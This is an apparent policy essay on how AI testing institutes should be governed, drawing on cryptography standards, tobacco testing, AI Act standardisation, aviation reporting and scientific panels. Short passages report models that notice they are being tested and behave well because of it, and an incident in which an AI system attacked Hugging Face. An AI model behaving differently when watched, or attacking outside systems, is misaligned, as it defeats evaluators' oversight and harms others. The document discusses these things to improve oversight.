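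The origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds became known in October 2026. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes them as "just timestamps". In 1997 and 1998, someone had started an ordinary random number generator from a computer's clock and tested its output until it gave a suitable curve. Valsorda's *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) confirmed this with a program that repeats the procedure. An NSA employee's memory of making the seeds from a joke about a pay rise had misled earlier searchers.

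The finding makes a backdoor unlikely. Even if the NSA could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had only about a billion choices. The attack that Valsorda considers would have needed about 2⁷⁰, roughly a trillion times as many. A billion choices would be enough to find a weakness as common as the one in Felten's example, but researchers would probably have noticed one that common in more than 25 years of study. However, the procedure yields about twice as many suitable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody has a good explanation for the missing ones.

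Most specialists already trusted these curves. Still, the NSA could have avoided decades of suspicion by keeping a record of how it made them. NIST could also have generated the seeds itself in public, as Felten suggested for a new set. An AI institute that relies on experts from a company or a spy agency has the same reason to demand records, which protect honest advisers as well as the public.

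### Why Simon and Speck failed

The NSA had less success with Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices that it published in 2013. The next year it began trying to add them to a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Experts do the technical work on these standards, and national standards bodies vote on the drafts.

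The NSA again had a strong position in the drafting, because two of its employees who had helped design the ciphers edited the proposed text and so handled the objections to their own work. Most of what outsiders know about the meetings comes from two experts who took part and were very critical of the NSA's conduct, but the votes fit their account of a divided committee.

Designers normally explain why they think a new cipher is safe and which attacks they have tried. The NSA did not publish such an explanation until 2017, and its discussion of security mostly cited other people's research. The NSA stated that every version had a safety margin of more than 25%, but experts on the committee calculated from its figures that about half fell short. The editors declined to say whether the NSA knew of any attacks that academics had not found.

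The draft needed the approval of about two-thirds of the countries that voted for or against it.

| Ballot | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Later in 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

Another 26 countries abstained in the first ballot, and many national bodies have nobody who can judge a cipher. The draft narrowly passed the threshold in the second ballot, but the committee decided that substantial objections remained and held a third. When 16 countries met in Wuhan in April 2018, eight voted to cancel the project, four voted for another ballot and four abstained. The committee explained that there was not enough confidence in the ciphers, but that it was not declaring them insecure.

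National voting alone does not explain why the NSA failed this time, because ISO also used it in 2005, when it accepted Dual_EC_DRBG into a standard. By 2014 the experts had read about the Snowden documents and knew what had happened at NIST. Several countries also sent cryptographers who could do their own analysis of the ciphers and who expected the NSA to prove its case. The two-thirds rule then allowed seven or eight countries to hold out against about twice as many.

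The victory was only partial. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* records that in November 2018 ISO published separate standards for using the two ciphers in radio tags. An organisation with many experts can take a proposal to several committees, while its critics may have time to follow only one.

### The cigarette test

Companies can also use their experts to influence how others measure the dangers of their products. Stella Bialous and Derek Yach showed this in *Whose standard is it, anyway?* (2001), using internal tobacco industry documents made public through lawsuits. Any national standards body could send delegates to ISO's tobacco committee, but many of the delegates worked for tobacco companies. CORESTA, an industry research association, carried out much of the science behind the committee's work and proposed test methods, which the committee then turned into international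 standards.

The best-known test uses a machine that smokes cigarettes and measures the tar and nicotine in the smoke. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* gives the settings for the standard ISO test and for a more intense one that ISO published in 2018.

| | Standard test | Intense test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each puff | 35 ml | 55 ml |
| Time between puffs | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
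| Smoke drawn per minute | 35 ml | 110 ml |
| Ventilation holes in the filter | Open | Blocked |

Ventilation holes let in air that dilutes the smoke. Smokers often cover the holes with their fingers or lips, and may puff harder on a weak cigarette, so a brand could do well on the standard test and still deliver a lot of tar. Bialous and Yach concluded that nobody should base a health claim on ISO's tobacco standards. Canada began requiring tests with the more intense settings in 2000, 18 years before ISO published its own version.

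The test was poor for other reasons besides the industry's place on the committee. The US Federal Trade Commission had used the same puff settings since the 1960s, and *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* notes that the whistleblower Jeffrey Wigand criticised its method in 1998 for underestimating tar and nicotine. No single setting can reproduce how everyone smokes. *Mandated lowering of toxicants in cigarette smoke*, which describes a proposal from a World Health Organization group, accepts that a full picture would probably need a wide range of puffing patterns. But the industry benefited from low readings, so it had no reason to hurry a replacement, and it supplied many of the people who would have had to develop one.

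Bialous and Yach urged health campaigners to take a larger part in ISO's work. The World Health Organization also set up its own network of laboratories, which writes test methods without the tobacco industry. The network costs more than participating in ISO, but it gives public health officials their own results to compare with the industry's.

In 2022 the EU's highest court upheld an EU law that relied on the ISO cigarette tests, which tobacco companies had helped to write. It ruled that the companies' participation did not by itself make the law invalid.

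### The committee behind the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also relies on outside standards. The act sets general requirements for risk management, human oversight and other matters in "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in policing or hiring. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are working out the details in a joint committee called JTC 21. If the European Commission accepts the finished standards, companies that follow them are presumed to comply with the law. The committee may therefore settle questions such as how a company must check its system for bias.

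Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) tries to establish who the members are. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, could not get a list because CEN and CENELEC do not publish one and the committee's secretariat did not answer its request. Instead, it looked for people who mentioned their membership online, often on LinkedIn, and found 143. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

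These figures are rough, because people who advertise their membership may differ from those who do not. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) at more than 300. If there are 300, the 78 business representatives that the campaigners identified make up only 26%, so the count does not prove that business has a majority. However, the Commission acknowledged that business does have a majority, calling this "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical". It added that civil society had clearly sent more experts than it does for other product safety laws.

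Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft, IBM and Huawei were each represented by four current employees. A multinational can join the national standards body of every EU country where it has a branch, and so place its staff in several delegations. One expert described watching people from seven countries raise their hands to make very similar points, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Consultants do not have to disclose who is paying them.

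Drafting gives large companies a further advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent a long time in standard-setting, said that work on a standard often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the more easily they can comply.

A balance rule like ANSI's would be hard to apply to JTC 21 because somebody would have to know whom each member works for. Members can see a list of names, but it shows each person's national standards body and not necessarily their employer. The campaigners complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions and opened an inquiry in September 2025. The European Commission replied that it had already told the campaigners it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations,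 so it lacks the records it would need to check the balance itself.

The Commission originally set a deadline of April 2025 for these standards. They were still in development when it replied to the ombudsman, and in November 2025 it proposed delaying most of the rules that depend on them by up to 16 months. It is therefore too early to tell whether the companies have weakened the final standards. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants preferred standards based on "best practice rather than enforceable requirements". He also said that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups mobilise everything they can.

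### Civil society with a seat but little influence

Giving civil society more seats would not necessarily correct this. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice with outsiders, and many non-profits joined. Access Now, a digital rights organisation and one of those non-profits, resigned in October 2020. It had not found that the partnership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically, and it thought civil society's role inside the partnership was shrinking. It also disagreed with other members about facial recognition, because it wanted to ban uses that allow mass surveillance.

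This was one organisation's judgement, and other non-profits stayed. The partnership also had no power over its members, so even a board full of campaigners could only have tried to persuade them. But Access Now's experience suggests that membership can take up a lot of a small organisation's staff time without giving it much influence. Its membership may also help companies claim they have consulted their critics.

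MSI Integrity, a non-profit that had studied such arrangements for a decade, reached a similar conclusion in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). It reviewed 40 international initiatives in which companies, civil society and sometimes governments set standards for business conduct. It examined their governance, their standards, and how they monitored companies and handled complaints. Only 13% included people from affected communities, such as workers or local residents, in their governing bodies. MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives had not been effective at holding companies to account or protecting human rights, though they could still be useful for discussion and building trust.

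The review gives better evidence of how the initiatives work than of their effect on workers, because it had no comparable group of industries without them. It also concerns human rights at companies, and an AI institute that only publishes test results would have an easier task. But the 13% figure suggests that a professional campaigner may fill the "civil society" seat on any board without the people the technology affects having a part in choosing who speaks for them.

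Some of the most important influence also takes place before anyone votes. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about how industry influences American AI policy. The experts most often named these channels:

- **Agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews).** Companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others, and their own measurements and approaches become the default.
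- **Advocacy (13).** Companies and trade associations lobby legislators directly.
- **Academic capture (10).** Companies influence what researchers study and which researchers become prominent, partly through funding, and the researchers in turn influence policymakers.
- **Information management (9).** Companies know more than governments do and choose what to share.

The numbers reflect these experts' concerns and don't measure how well each channel works. None of the 17 came from industry, and a company lobbyist might have described much of the same activity as providing useful expertise. Wei and colleagues stress that some industry participation is desirable, and count it as capture only if it leads to policy that harms the public interest. Still, a vote on a board doesn't directly address any of the four channels. If an institute's members all accept a company's way of measuring danger,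 a civil society representative can vote on every report without ever questioning the measurement.

Governments can find themselves in the same position. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint tests by the international network of AI institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from labelling data to designing tasks about fraud and phishing, and its staff were credited as co-authors of a report. But the published documents do not show it running a model in any of the three tests. The paper also examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that a team that designed an evaluation was at most partly independent if others controlled the computers, funding and model access. The study relied on documents, so it may have missed unrecorded work, but its findings fit the experience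 at NIST, where formal authority was of little use without the ability to check.

### Paying people to attend

The simplest remedy is to pay for participation. The EU funds consumer groups, trade unions and some other organisations to take part in setting standards, and offers grants to individual experts. This has probably helped bring more of them into JTC 21, as the Commission believes, but there is little evidence on whether it has changed the drafts.

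The amount of time people can give matters as much as their number. Suppose that each of the 78 business representatives found by Corporate Europe Observatory spends ten hours a week on the committee, and each of the 13 from civil society spends four. Business would then outnumber civil society by six to one in people but by 15 to one in hours. Doubling the number of civil society members would reduce the ratio of hours to 7.5 to one, and paying the original 13 to work ten hours a week would reduce it to six to one. A travel grant would do much less, because most of the work takes place between meetings.

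The consumer advocates in American electricity cases had their own staff and expert witnesses, which probably helps explain their influence. An AI institute could give its civil society members a budget to hire their own technical advisers. It should also require every expert to disclose their employer and any client with an interest in the matter. Disclosure costs almost nothing and would show other members when several people are speaking for one company.

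### Experts on the public payroll

An institute that employs its own experts can judge for itself what an interested party tells it. The European Commission has taken this approach with the AI Act. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. The Commission says early involvement lets its staff catch problems that would otherwise lead it to reject a finished standard, as it often did when it relied on outside consultants.

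One example suggests that such staff can resist an industry's preferred text. The European Commission found that an existing international standard for managing AI did not fit the act, because it dealt with risks to the organisation using AI rather than risks to people's health, safety and rights. A body without its own experts might have adopted the standard because it was ready and widely used. However, a dozen reviewers cannot redo the work of hundreds of drafters, and they are less likely to notice what the drafters left out.

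Public institutes also have to recruit many of these experts from the companies they test, and may later lose them to the same companies. In-house staff do not protect an institute from its own government either, as the halt to the American AI centre's reports showed.

### Open competitions

Competitions make it harder for any one party to control the technical arguments. When NIST needed a new encryption standard in 1997, it invited designs from anyone in the world and accepted 15 as candidates. The competing teams and other cryptographers spent years publicly trying to break them. In 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design, which is still used worldwide. Vint Cerf, who was on the 2014 panel and worked for Google, called this process a prime example of openness.

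A later competition gives better evidence that the method catches mistakes. In 2016 NIST asked for cryptography that could withstand quantum computers. Two candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, survived several rounds of review before outside researchers broke both in 2022. Breaking one version of Rainbow took about a weekend on a laptop, and breaking one version of SIKE took about an hour on a single processor. NIST had not yet standardised either. Dual_EC_DRBG had a known weakness when NIST adopted it, but no rival team stood to gain from pressing NIST about it.

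The competition was also slow, since NIST published the first resulting standards only in August 2024. An AI institute could run shorter contests for better test methods, in which outsiders try to make a dangerous model pass or a safe one fail. It would have to keep some of the final test questions secret, because companies could otherwise train their models to answer them.

Contests work best when everyone can recognise a failure. Anyone with the right skills can repeat an attack on a cipher and see that it works, but no experiment can establish how much bias in a hiring system is acceptable. For such decisions, a public body would do better to pay representatives of job applicants and workers to attend, and to leave the final choice to someone who has to defend it publicly.

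## Access to models and control over what is published

Experts can't evaluate a model if its developer doesn't give them access to it. ITS Rio and CEBRI expect shared governance to help, because people would trust a jointly governed institute and so give it more information. They do not say who could stop the institute from publishing what it learned.

### What companies give and what they keep

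Most AI safety institutes rely on voluntary access, which means that a company lets them test a model and may withdraw its permission. With basic access, testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes before the model's release. A company may also give them a version of the model without the usual safeguards, the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), internal documents or interviews with staff.

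Access to a model's reasoning can change the result of an evaluation. Some models write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. Evaluators who cannot read this may conclude that a model is safe when it is behaving well because it recognises the test. Apollo Research (2026) points out that evaluators with voluntary access see the reasoning only when the company makes it available.

When evaluators get access to a model also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it.

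A company can restrict a test without refusing it, for instance by allowing only a few days for it. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe a model too hard also risk losing access to it.

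Even the British institute, with its large budget and links to the prime minister, has had to wait for access to a model. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, before giving the institute access. Google had signed loosely worded commitments on outside testing the year before. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking them, but Google said it had kept them.

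Google owned the model, so it could have refused a board of professors and trade unionists as easily as a ministry. In the Brazilian institute, the industry seats would probably go to Brazilian firms, while most of the leading models belong to American and Chinese companies. A seat might make local firms more forthcoming, but they could not give access to a model they do not own. The institute could still test models that anyone can download, although these are usually some months behind the best.

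A law can force companies to give access to their models, which a board cannot do. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to a general-purpose model for an evaluation. Since August 2026, the office has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing.

Where access remains voluntary, an institute benefits considerably from the right to publish refusals. Suppose that 20 of 100 new models have a serious flaw. Companies refuse tests of all 20, and of 8 sound models because they have real secrets to protect. The institute has no time to test another 32 sound models. If readers know only that 60 models have no report, they should estimate a 20 in 60, or 33%, chance that any one of them is flawed. If the institute names the 28 refusals, the estimate rises to 20 in 28, or 71%, for those models and falls to zero for the other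 32. This is unfair to the developers of the 8 sound models, but it discourages companies from refusing tests to hide flaws.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies as "embedded" evaluators, with access like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the companies made these promises under public and political pressure, so the promises are poor evidence that trust alone gets evaluators access.

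Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack the necessary access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It also asks for public reports. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) describes what OpenAI wanted in return, including time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such short delays are common in computer security, where early publication could help attackers.

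The two sides soon disagreed about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies held this position until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by the 8th. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew chose what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports.

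Companies have reason to worry about secrets, since an evaluator who has seen how one company trains its models would be valuable to another. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a risk. The amount of computing power behind a model is one likely example. A company with the right to redact secrets can therefore remove evidence that outsiders need, even if it acts in good faith.

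Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that Apollo accepted. The table compares these two agreements with two reviews that METR carried out at Anthropic.

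| Assessment | What the evaluator sees | What the company can do to the report | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal version of the company's risk report | Veto it or redact any part | METR reported that Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | The internal risk report and extensive other private data | Redact information that is not public | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether a finding depended on it |
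| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Request redactions, and bar results on models that only OpenAI uses | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training records and some staff | Request redactions, though not because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions limit the conclusions |

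The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in the table, because Apollo and others think some of the worst dangers arise before release. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will read them, but the public will not. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they may see more.

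Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must also involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots and that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

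For METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company was checking the text. The public therefore has an outside opinion on a document it cannot read in full, but has to trust METR on whatever rests on the private parts.

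One remedy is for evaluators to judge the redactions too. In March, METR (2026) compared the full and public versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's cuts against four criteria. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and let a neutral arbitrator make binding decisions on access. The company could propose an alternative to the evaluator's request, as large platforms already can when researchers request data under the EU's Digital Services Act. If information were still missing, the evaluator could report that there was too little evidence for a conclusion, so the company would gain less by withholding information.

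These cases also bear on the trust claim, because METR got some of the deepest access that any outsider has described, though no AI company governs or pays it. It used that access to publish a finding that Anthropic may not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company will evidently give access to a body without having a seat on its board. METR's personal ties to people at AI companies may have made this easier, and another institute might not have them.

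Governments keep secrets about testing too. American officials halted the national centre's reports. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes how the White House cyber office withheld key documents about the voluntary testing scheme from a non-profit, despite an agreement reached after a lawsuit.

### How an airline, a union and a regulator share reports

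American aviation offers a closer test of whether sharing control makes people readier to hand over information. Pilots and mechanics know about many errors that nobody else noticed, but admitting one to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could cost them their licence. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, which grew out of a trial at American Airlines in 1994, the regulator, the airline and usually the employees' union review such reports together. It works like this:

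1. The three parties sign an agreement that covers one group of employees, such as an airline's pilots.
2. An employee reports an error or hazard, normally within about a day.
3. A committee with one member from each party decides whether to accept the report. It excludes crimes, drug or alcohol use, falsification and intentional disregard for safety.
4. If it accepts the report, the FAA does not seek a fine or suspend the employee's licence.
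5. The committee looks for the cause and can recommend a remedy, such as training. An employee who refuses the remedy can lose the protection.

The three members are supposed to agree on every decision, but if they cannot agree on how to handle an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides. Control is therefore less shared than it first appears. The union and the airline can argue about a violation but cannot block the regulator's decision, and they still take part.

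About 70 airlines had joined by 2008, and by the early 2010s a national database held well over 100,000 of the reports. Without them, the FAA would probably never have heard of most of these events. This supports the trust claim, but protection from punishment probably explains much of the reporting. Employees have a strong personal reason to report once the FAA may already know about their mistake. An AI company that reveals a flaw in its model gets no comparable benefit unless it would otherwise have been punished for the flaw.

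Trust was also fragile. In 2008 the pilots' reporting programme at American Airlines lapsed, at least for a time, because the company and the union could not agree on protection from discipline by the airline. The FAA had not changed its rules, but the union's doubts about the airline were enough to stop the programme. A shared body needs the continuing confidence of every party, and can stop receiving information when any two of them are in dispute.

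The main official criticism was about how the FAA used the reports. In May 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general called the programme, as the FAA was running it, a "missed opportunity". The FAA had no way to compile all the reports and look for national trends, and its vague guidance let airlines apply the programme inconsistently. In December 2013 the inspector general found that a newer national system had made progress, but that FAA inspectors still had limited access to it.

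Poor management was part of the problem, but the agreements also made the data hard to use. Airlines kept the original reports, the FAA could see only some of the information when it was outside the committee, and the law shielded voluntary reports from public requests. An AI institute that won companies' trust on similar terms might learn a lot that it could not publish.

### NASA as a neutral holder

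Aviation also has an older reporting system that relies on separation instead of shared control. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about altitude. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975 and offered limited protection from penalties. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA took over handling the reports. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA receives the reports, removes anything that identifies the sender and publishes many of them in a public database. It passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities. By the late 2010s NASA was receiving around 100,000 reports a year, although this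 figure includes many copies from the airline programmes.

The FAA had offered protection before NASA became involved, so moving the reports to NASA seems to have mattered in its own right. NASA did not need a board of airlines and unions to win pilots' trust, because it had technical skill and no power to punish anyone. Most AI safety institutes could offer both. A weakness of the system is that NASA can't ask a pilot further questions once it has removed the name from a report.

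A neutral holder of data can still protect an industry from bad news. Between 2001 and 2004, NASA interviewed about 24,000 airline pilots for a separate survey of safety problems, in a project that cost about $11 million. Airlines had no vote at NASA, but in 2007 it refused the Associated Press's request for the results, partly because they might harm public confidence in the airlines and their commercial welfare. NASA released a redacted version only after Congress and the press objected.

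### Governments approve the climate summaries

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) lets governments, which have a stake in its findings, approve part of the text. Scientists write the long reports and draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line in a meeting that lasts for days, and every sentence needs consensus. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which governments do not edit line by line.

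Delegates bargain over the wording until nobody objects strongly enough to block it. If they instead vetoed whatever they disliked, and each of 195 governments had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a sentence, only about 14% of sentences would survive (0.99¹⁹⁵).

Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts of IPCC policymaker summaries with the approved versions in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016). They found that government review and approval generally made the summaries longer, so governments do not mainly cut text. But longer summaries are not always clearer, and a word count can miss the removal of a few important sentences.

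At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, delegates cut almost 75% of the summary's text on international cooperation, according to Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the work on the underlying chapter. He suggested calling the result a summary "by" policymakers rather than "for" them. Governments also objected to figures that sorted countries by income, because such categories could matter in negotiations over who should cut emissions. Stavins did not accuse the delegates of changing the science, and the full chapter kept the material they had removed from the summary.

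In return, governments that have approved a sentence find it hard to dispute later. This helps when the same governments negotiate a treaty, where a summary that scientists wrote alone might have less weight. An AI institute would gain less from seeking such approval. Its typical finding is that a particular company's model failed a test, and the company's agreement would be useful but hardly worth weeks of negotiation.

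Approval binds only the governments that remain in the panel. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC along with 65 other organisations. American scientists can still contribute as authors if others nominate them, but there would be no American delegate to approve the summaries. The next summary is not due before 2027, so it is too early to know how this will affect the wording. Delegates may find it easier to agree with one fewer veto. But the panel also loses a major funder, and an American government can more easily dismiss a text it had no part in approving.

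### The cancer agency keeps industry out of the vote

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, takes the opposite approach. It classifies substances and other exposures by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer. For each review, it selects a working group of scientists and checks them for conflicts of interest. They meet in Lyon for about a week to revise drafts they wrote beforehand and decide on a classification, and no government or company approves the result.

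Companies can send observers with scientific credentials, who may attend the meeting and speak if the chair allows it, but cannot draft text or take part in the classification. The agency also invites specialists who have essential knowledge but a conflict of interest. They can answer questions, but they do not write about the cancer evidence or help decide the classification. The rule is useful because it lets the agency hear from experts with a conflict of interest without letting them judge the evidence.

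In March 2015 a working group of 17 scientists at the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, as probably carcinogenic to humans. The company rejected the result and campaigned against the agency, and members of the US Congress later questioned its American funding. Monsanto had sent an observer but had no seat on the working group, where it could at least have argued for a different classification or delayed the decision. It therefore had to attack the finding publicly, after publication.

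The agency's critics had some serious points. European and American regulators concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. This does not prove the working group wrong, because the agency asks whether something can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while regulators also consider how much exposure people get. Reuters reported in 2017 that the group's chair had known of unpublished data showing no link with cancer, which the agency's rules did not allow the group to consider. Soon after the meeting, an invited specialist with ties to an environmental group became a paid consultant to lawyers suing Monsanto, which shows that a rule aimed at companies can miss other people with something to gain.

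| Body | Who writes the findings | Who can change or stop them | What industry can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, summary for policymakers | Scientists | Governments, by consensus, within limits the scientists enforce | Send observers and comment on drafts |
| IARC | Selected scientists | The same scientists | Observe, and speak if the chair allows it |
| Health Effects Institute | Researchers, with a separate review committee | The institute's own committees | Pay half the core budget and suggest questions |
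| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | The evaluators | The company, through redactions and limits on access | Host the evaluators and approve some of their staff |

### Should companies govern the body that tests them?

One objection to the Brazilian design, suggested by the cancer agency's rule, is that a company should have no part in governing a body that tests its products. The company has a direct interest in the result, and on a small board it may need only one or two allies to get its way. Even without voting, a board member who sees the test questions in advance could help the company train its next model to pass them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, stress that evaluators, like developers, need privacy, partly to protect unreleased tests.

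Contrary to what ITS Rio and CEBRI predict, company seats on the board could reduce the flow of information to an institute, at least for the most sensitive information. Anthropic is unlikely to show an institute an unreleased model if someone from OpenAI will read the results at the next board meeting. Companies already fear that individual evaluators might carry secrets to a rival, and a rival on the board would be worse.

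Supporters of mixed boards can reply that the cancer agency works mainly from published studies, so Monsanto could not end the review by refusing to cooperate. An AI company often can end an institute's review that way. Keeping the company off the board does not remove this power, and may only move the bargaining over access and redactions into a private contract. At a board meeting with published minutes, the company would have to argue its case in front of unions, scientists and officials. Companies also know which tests are out of date and which risks their own staff worry about, and an institute that never hears from them will waste time.

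The reply has some merit, but it supports letting companies be heard more than letting them decide. Companies can explain their technology as observers or on an advisory panel, and published contracts would show the bargaining over access at least as well as minutes would. If companies will cooperate only in exchange for a vote on the findings, the institute gains access by giving up the independence that made its findings valuable.

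A mixed board could still keep seats for industry if it divided its decisions. All the members could discuss broad priorities, the budget and how the institute should protect confidential data. A separate group, whose members neither work for an AI company nor depend on one, would choose the models and tests and approve the reports. A company whose model the institute tested would get a fixed period to correct errors and identify secrets, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. The ministry should follow the same rule for findings, with a narrow exception for security.

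This arrangement would not make a company give the institute access to its models. The institute would also need either a legal right to access, like the AI Office's, or enough public attention that refusing access would harm the company more than a bad report would.
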